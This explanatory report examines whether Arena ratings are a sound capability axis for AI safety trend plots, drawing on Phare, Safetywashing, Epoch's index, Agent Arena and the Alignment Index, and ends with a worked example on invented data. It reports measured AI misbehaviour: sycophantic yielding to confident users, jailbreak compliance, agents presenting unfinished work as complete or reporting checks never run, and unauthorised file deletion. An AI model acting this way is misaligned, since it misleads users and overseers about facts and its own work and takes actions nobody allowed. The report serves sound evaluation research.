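A tendency to agree with the user could have a similar effect. Ten of the 17 models got significantly worse at debunking claims as users sounded more confident, by up to 15%. Models that give in to confident users would do badly on this test but may gain a few votes on Arena.

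### What happened when models had to be brief

Phare's best-supported result for anyone using Arena ratings comes from an experiment that varied the models' instructions. The researchers asked the misinformation questions with either neutral instructions or a request to answer briefly. Resistance fell significantly in 11 of the 17 models when they were asked to be brief, by up to 20%. Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal needs room to point out the false premise and say what is wrong with it.

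AI judges often prefer longer answers, so they could have marked the short ones down unfairly. Le Jeune and colleagues checked 50 brief and 50 ordinary answers by hand and found three scoring errors in each group. The check was small, but it gives no sign that the judges caused the drop.

The result supports the concern that style control can remove real quality along with length. However, asking a model to be brief isn't quite the same as testing one that usually writes short answers. Such a model may have learned to put the correction first, while one that usually writes long answers may drop it when told to be brief.

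### The second version of Phare

The second version added reasoning models and a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. It nearly reversed the first version's conclusion about Arena. Giskard now called the rating "a strong predictor of hallucination robustness" but reported almost no link to misinformation resistance and none to bias.

Part of the change may come from the reasoning models. They did better at debunking and tend to have high ratings, so adding them could turn a slightly falling line into a rising one. The ratings may also have changed from plain to style-controlled between the two versions. Without coefficients or a date for the ratings, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

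The post is also inconsistent. It reports almost no link between the rating and misinformation resistance, but lists misinformation as an area where more capable models are safer. It also lists jailbreaks that hide a request in a code as such an area, yet reports that less capable models resist them better because they struggle to decode the request. The post further reports that the newest flagship models were no better on factuality than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. If so, the strong link between hallucination and the rating can't come from progress on factuality between flagship generations. It may come from debunking, or from differences between small and large models.

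Giskard suggests that the lack of correlation between the rating and resistance to misinformation may mean sycophancy raises the rating, because users prefer models that don't contradict them. That is possible, but the bias would have to be much larger than it appears in the Arena votes to hide a strong trend across models as different as GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Giskard's other suggestion, that resisting misinformation needs specialised training, explains the flat plot just as well.

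Giskard sells software for testing AI systems, so it gains if customers believe that public rankings miss important failures. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance helped fund Phare. There is no obvious sign that Google's support helped its models, which did badly on the jailbreak test. Giskard has released its code and part of its data, so other researchers could rerun the tests and calculate the missing coefficients.

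### Models with similar ratings can behave very differently

The jailbreak results differ by company in the same way as the results from the tests of forbidden tools. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of attempts. Every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted less than half, and one of them resisted only 27%. Both companies have had models near the top of Arena's ranking, so a model's rating alone would be a poor guide to how it responds to a jailbreak.

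Sycophancy varies just as widely. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the view implied in the user's message. Among current flagship models, the score ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because companies differ this much, the slope of a plot against the Arena rating can depend heavily on which companies' models a study includes.

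Some recent studies avoid the rating. Conlon and Schwardmann plotted flattery and agreement against models' release dates, which voters cannot influence. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, compared models of different sizes within the same family, which removes most differences between companies. Canale also collected earlier findings on size and found that the direction of the trend with size depended on the risk. Several studies reported more sycophancy in larger models, while the results for jailbreaks conflicted or showed no trend. Most of those comparisons used only two to five sizes from a single family, so they have even fewer data points than the plots against Arena.

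## Other capability scales and how to check a trend against them

Researchers who distrust the Arena rating can instead use benchmark scores, release dates or prices, which Arena's voters don't directly influence. But each of these has faults, and switching is worthwhile only if the rating and measured ability differ enough to change a study's result.

### How closely the rating follows ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' Arena ratings with a general capability score built from 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.62, nearly as high as the average correlation between the individual benchmarks, 0.68. This comparison slightly favors the rating, because a score combining 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any single benchmark. The 0.62 estimate is also imprecise. Even if all 26 chat models in the study had a rating, the 95% confidence interval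 would run from about 0.31 to 0.81.

A rating that correlates at 0.62 with capability could still correlate at up to 0.78 with something unrelated to capability.

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether pairwise preferences can recover a ranking by accuracy. It used five benchmarks with checkable answers, including the science test GPQA Diamond and the factual test SimpleQA. Language models judged pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned their choices into a ranking. Kendall's tau between this ranking and the accuracy ranking was above 0.79 overall. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

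In 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. For example, answers that fell into repetition lost far more often in these comparisons, but repetition made no difference when one answer was right and the other wrong. A ranking based only on the uninformative comparisons still had a tau of 0.68, perhaps because better models also write more polished answers.

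This shows that preferences can track ability, but the judges were language models and every question had a correct answer. Some requests, such as one for a letter to a landlord, have no correct answer, and two leading models will often both get an easy question right. Appearance therefore probably matters most at the top of Arena's ranking, where the models are hardest to separate.

Training on votes can also weaken the link, as the *RSI Arena* experiment suggests.

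### Combining many benchmarks

Ren and colleagues' capability score is a principal component, a weighted sum of test results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's result on one benchmark, rescaled so that the average across models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The squared weights add up to 1, and within that limit the weights are the ones that make the total vary most between models. When scores on the tests rise and fall together, the total is close to an average. Among chat models, the total captured 71% of the variance in the 12 tests. Among the models the paper lists, it ranged from −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

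Ren and colleagues used the score to find safety tests that mostly measure capability. They correlated each safety test with the score and found that many ranked models in much the same order as it did. MT-Bench, which they counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79. They also counted Arena as an alignment test, although most researchers in this field now use it as the capability axis. They worried that a developer could train a bigger model, see its result on such a test rise, and call that progress on safety. They named this practice safetywashing.

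"Safetywashing" treats a correlation with capability below 0.4 as low, and notes that a low correlation doesn't make a safety test good. Checking the correlation is useful before plotting a trend. If a supposed honesty test correlates at 0.8 with capability, it may be another knowledge test, and an upward trend would be weak evidence about honesty.

A principal component is harder to build for current models. Every model needs a result on every test, and adding ten weak models to the study changes every model's score because it changes the averages. The 12 benchmarks from 2024 would also barely separate the best models, because they include school maths and common-sense questions that those models now answer almost perfectly.

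The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, handles missing and outdated tests better. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using a curve much like Arena's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. Near the top of the curve, large differences in capability produce small differences in score, so the fit needs harder benchmarks to separate strong models. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get capability scores on the same scale if other models' results link their benchmarks.

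The index still depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and developers can train for well-known benchmarks just as they can tune models for Arena voters. A model that is strong at maths and mediocre at everything else gets an intermediate score. But the index's errors probably have little to do with flattery, so it makes a good second axis. The choice of axis can greatly affect comparisons between companies, since OpenAI's models did far better on this index than on Arena's text leaderboard in autumn 2026.

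### A single benchmark, a date or a price

The simplest alternative is accuracy on one test with known answers. Anyone can check how the score was calculated, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68, many pairs of models will rank in the opposite order on the second benchmark. The test can also overlap with the safety measure. For example, plotting hallucination against SimpleQA accuracy would be partly circular, because both count false answers to factual questions.

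When a benchmark uses an AI judge, its scores again depend on the judge's taste. Arena (2026) found that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that a Gemini 2.5 model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79% with one judge and 49% with another.

Release dates, which Conlon and Schwardmann used, are easy to look up. Leading models' Arena ratings used to rise almost in a straight line with release date, by about 160 points a year. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 70 points above that line, which could reflect faster progress, more appealing answers or the switch to style control.

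The main problem with dates is that training methods, safety work and the mix of users change along with capability. A decline in refusals between 2024 and 2026 may mean only that developers decided to make their models refuse less. Ordering models by date also puts small new models ahead of strong older ones. Arena added the small Granite 4.1 8B to its text leaderboard in May 2026, after Claude Opus 4.7 had appeared on the site, but in November its rating was 196 points below the "High" version of Opus 4.7.

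Price is a rough guide to how much computing power a model uses. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on programming work, gives the median cost of a task alongside each score. Among its fifteen leaders on 22 November, the rank correlation between cost and score was 0.66, but some of the exceptions are large:

| Agent | Coding Index | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 |
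| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | $5.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | $13.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) | 1,275 | $1.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,263 | $16.98 |

GPT-6.1 Terra did slightly better than Fable 5.1 at a tenth of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra at less than half the cost, so comparing prices across years is especially misleading. Cost per task also rises with the amount a model writes, so using it to measure capability makes the measure depend on length again. A study that uses price should use the list price per token and compare only models on sale at the same time.

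### Arena's other leaderboards

Arena has several newer rankings that look like independent checks on the text rating but still depend on users' approval to varying degrees.

Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, ranks models on roughly the hardest 5.5% of prompts, which pose specialist problems from real work. People who ask such questions may be better at spotting wrong answers and probably want less reassurance, but they still vote for the answer they prefer. With only 5.5% of the votes, the margin of error is also about four times as wide, so ±5 points becomes roughly ±21. Expert ratings can therefore help test a trend across a wide range of models, but they are too imprecise to order the top ten.

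AutoEval ranks new models without waiting for people to vote on them. Arena launched it on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes, has the new model answer real prompts, and uses the reward model to predict how people would vote. It then fits these predictions together with human votes on other models. For models released after the training data ended in April, the resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes.

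That result helps a developer who needs a score quickly, but it makes AutoEval almost useless as a check on the rating. If voters like compliments, an accurate prediction of their votes will include that preference. The reward model could even strengthen it, as Shapira and colleagues' results with other reward models suggest. Arena labels these scores until it has enough human votes, and a study that uses them should record the label.

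A scale can also rank models in nearly the right order but distort the gaps between them. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge Arena battles and compared the resulting ratings of 55 models with those from human votes. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.98, but the ratings were off by 27 to 63 points on average. Strong models tended to come out too high and weak ones too low. This stretches the scale, so a safety trend would look shallower per 100 points even with the models in the right order. Using the size of the judge's preference instead of just a win or loss cut the average error to 18 points. These were general-purpose judges, and Arena's own reward model appears to do better, with most of its scores inside the live confidence intervals.

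Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, moves further away from votes. Arena (2026) randomly assigns a model to each session in which an agent does a job for a user, such as fixing code or preparing a spreadsheet. A model's score on each signal is an estimated treatment effect:

effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

Random assignment keeps any model from systematically getting easier jobs. In August, Claude Opus 5 (High) had a net improvement of 12.19% over the average (Arena, 2026).

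The first version averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether it called a tool that doesn't exist

The first three depend on users' reactions, and a flattering agent might attract praise. Deception could also raise the score. Arena describes agents that present unfinished work as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who believes such an agent may click "approve", so a study that plots deception against the overall Agent Arena score could be circular.

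The last two signals come from the agent's actions and are better candidates for a capability axis. Before 12 October, Arena's command signal measured only recovery after errors, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. The new version, Bash Reliability, counts failures per command, using a language model to determine which were the agent's fault. It doesn't depend on users' taste, but it covers only one skill, and scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

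The November Coding Index shows why the separate signals are worth checking. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points but trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 8 points on task completion. Its lead presumably came from the other signals, which are praise, steerability (how well the agent deals with corrections) and command reliability. Fable 5.2 ranked only eighth on the text leaderboard, and the text leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked seventh for coding.

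### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index measures safety, so it belongs on the vertical axis of a plot of safety against capability. For the first version, published on 8 October 2026, Arena searched 90,000 agent sessions for three failures: actions the user had not authorised, words or facts credited to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Examples included deleting files without permission and reporting checks the agent had never run.

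These measures overlap less with the text rating because text voters never see what an agent does over a whole session. Some overlap remains because chat answers can also credit a quotation to the wrong person, and the training that makes a model pleasant in chat may affect how it reports on its own work.

Arena reports that alignment improved across generations, but this doesn't establish that capability caused the improvement, because newer models also went through different safety training. Some of the failures may also be plain mistakes. An agent that loses track of which document contained a fact will credit the wrong source, and a more able agent will do so less often. Ren and colleagues warned about this, so each of the three signals should be compared separately with a benchmark scale. *Pressure Reveals Character* found a general factor behind many alignment behaviours, but a single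 combined score could still hide a signal that moves in the opposite direction.

On 3 December Arena added a preview of an agent safety ranking that doesn't use votes. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times on 15 open-weight models, with no internet access. Another set of models judged whether the agent had complied. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

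MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied with 44.2% of requests on a single attempt, and with 68.3% at least once in five attempts. If every request had the same 44.2% chance on each independent attempt, the second figure would be about 95%, so the model must consistently refuse some requests and accept others. Agents that began by calling a tool complied 26.9% of the time, while those that first replied in words complied 2.1% of the time. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, and a trend among these 15 models might not hold for the leading companies' products.

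### Working through a check

A researcher who finds a trend against the Arena rating can test it with data that are mostly public. The nine models below are invented. Three companies each have a small, a medium and a large model, and the manipulation score includes points for flattery:

| Model | Benchmark index | Plain rating | Style-controlled rating | Manipulation score | Part due to flattery |
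|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small | 40 | 1,420 | 1,400 | 32 | 22 |
| A medium | 50 | 1,460 | 1,440 | 30 | 21 |
| A large | 60 | 1,500 | 1,480 | 28 | 20 |
| B small | 40 | 1,380 | 1,380 | 23 | 12 |
| B medium | 50 | 1,420 | 1,420 | 18 | 9 |
| B large | 60 | 1,460 | 1,460 | 19 | 11 |
| C small | 40 | 1,340 | 1,360 | 11 | 1 |
| C medium | 50 | 1,380 | 1,400 | 12 | 3 |
| C large | 60 | 1,420 | 1,440 | 7 | 0 |

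A good first check is to plot the manipulation score against the rating with and without style control, and against a scale that doesn't use preferences, such as the benchmark index. The manipulation score rises by 10 points for every 100 points of plain rating and by 6 for every 100 points of style-controlled rating, but falls by 2 for every 10 points on the benchmark index. This disagreement suggests that something other than ability is producing the rise.

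The next step is to compare models within each company. At all three companies, manipulation is 4 points lower for the large model than for the small one, while both ratings are 80 points higher. A fit with one common slope and a separate intercept for each company gives a fall of 5 points per 100 rating points. The plain-rating plot slopes upwards only because company A has both the highest ratings and the most manipulative models. Even the within-company slope will be somewhat off if the companies tune their large models harder for voters than their small ones, so the fit is worth repeating with the benchmark index.

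Then remove the part of the safety score that voters may reward. Without flattery, the three companies' models score almost the same, between 7 and 11, and the direction of the trend no longer depends on the axis. The table gives the correlations with 95% confidence intervals:

| Capability axis | Full manipulation score | Without flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 0.55 (−0.18 to 0.89) | −0.58 (−0.90 to 0.13) |
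| Style-controlled rating | 0.26 (−0.49 to 0.79) | −0.79 (−0.95 to −0.27) |
| Benchmark index | −0.19 (−0.76 to 0.54) | −0.94 (−0.99 to −0.75) |

The intervals matter as much as the signs, because with nine models even the 0.55 in the first plot is compatible with no trend. The fitted line alone would not show this. The within-company fall of 5 points has an interval from 0.9 to 9.1, so it is clearer than any of the pooled results for the full score. All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because models from the same company tend to resemble one another.

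The researchers could fairly report that larger models from the same company manipulated slightly less, and that the companies differed mainly in flattery. If manipulation had risen on all three axes and within each company, votes would be unlikely to explain the rise. Capability would be a serious candidate, along with anything else companies change when they build a larger model.
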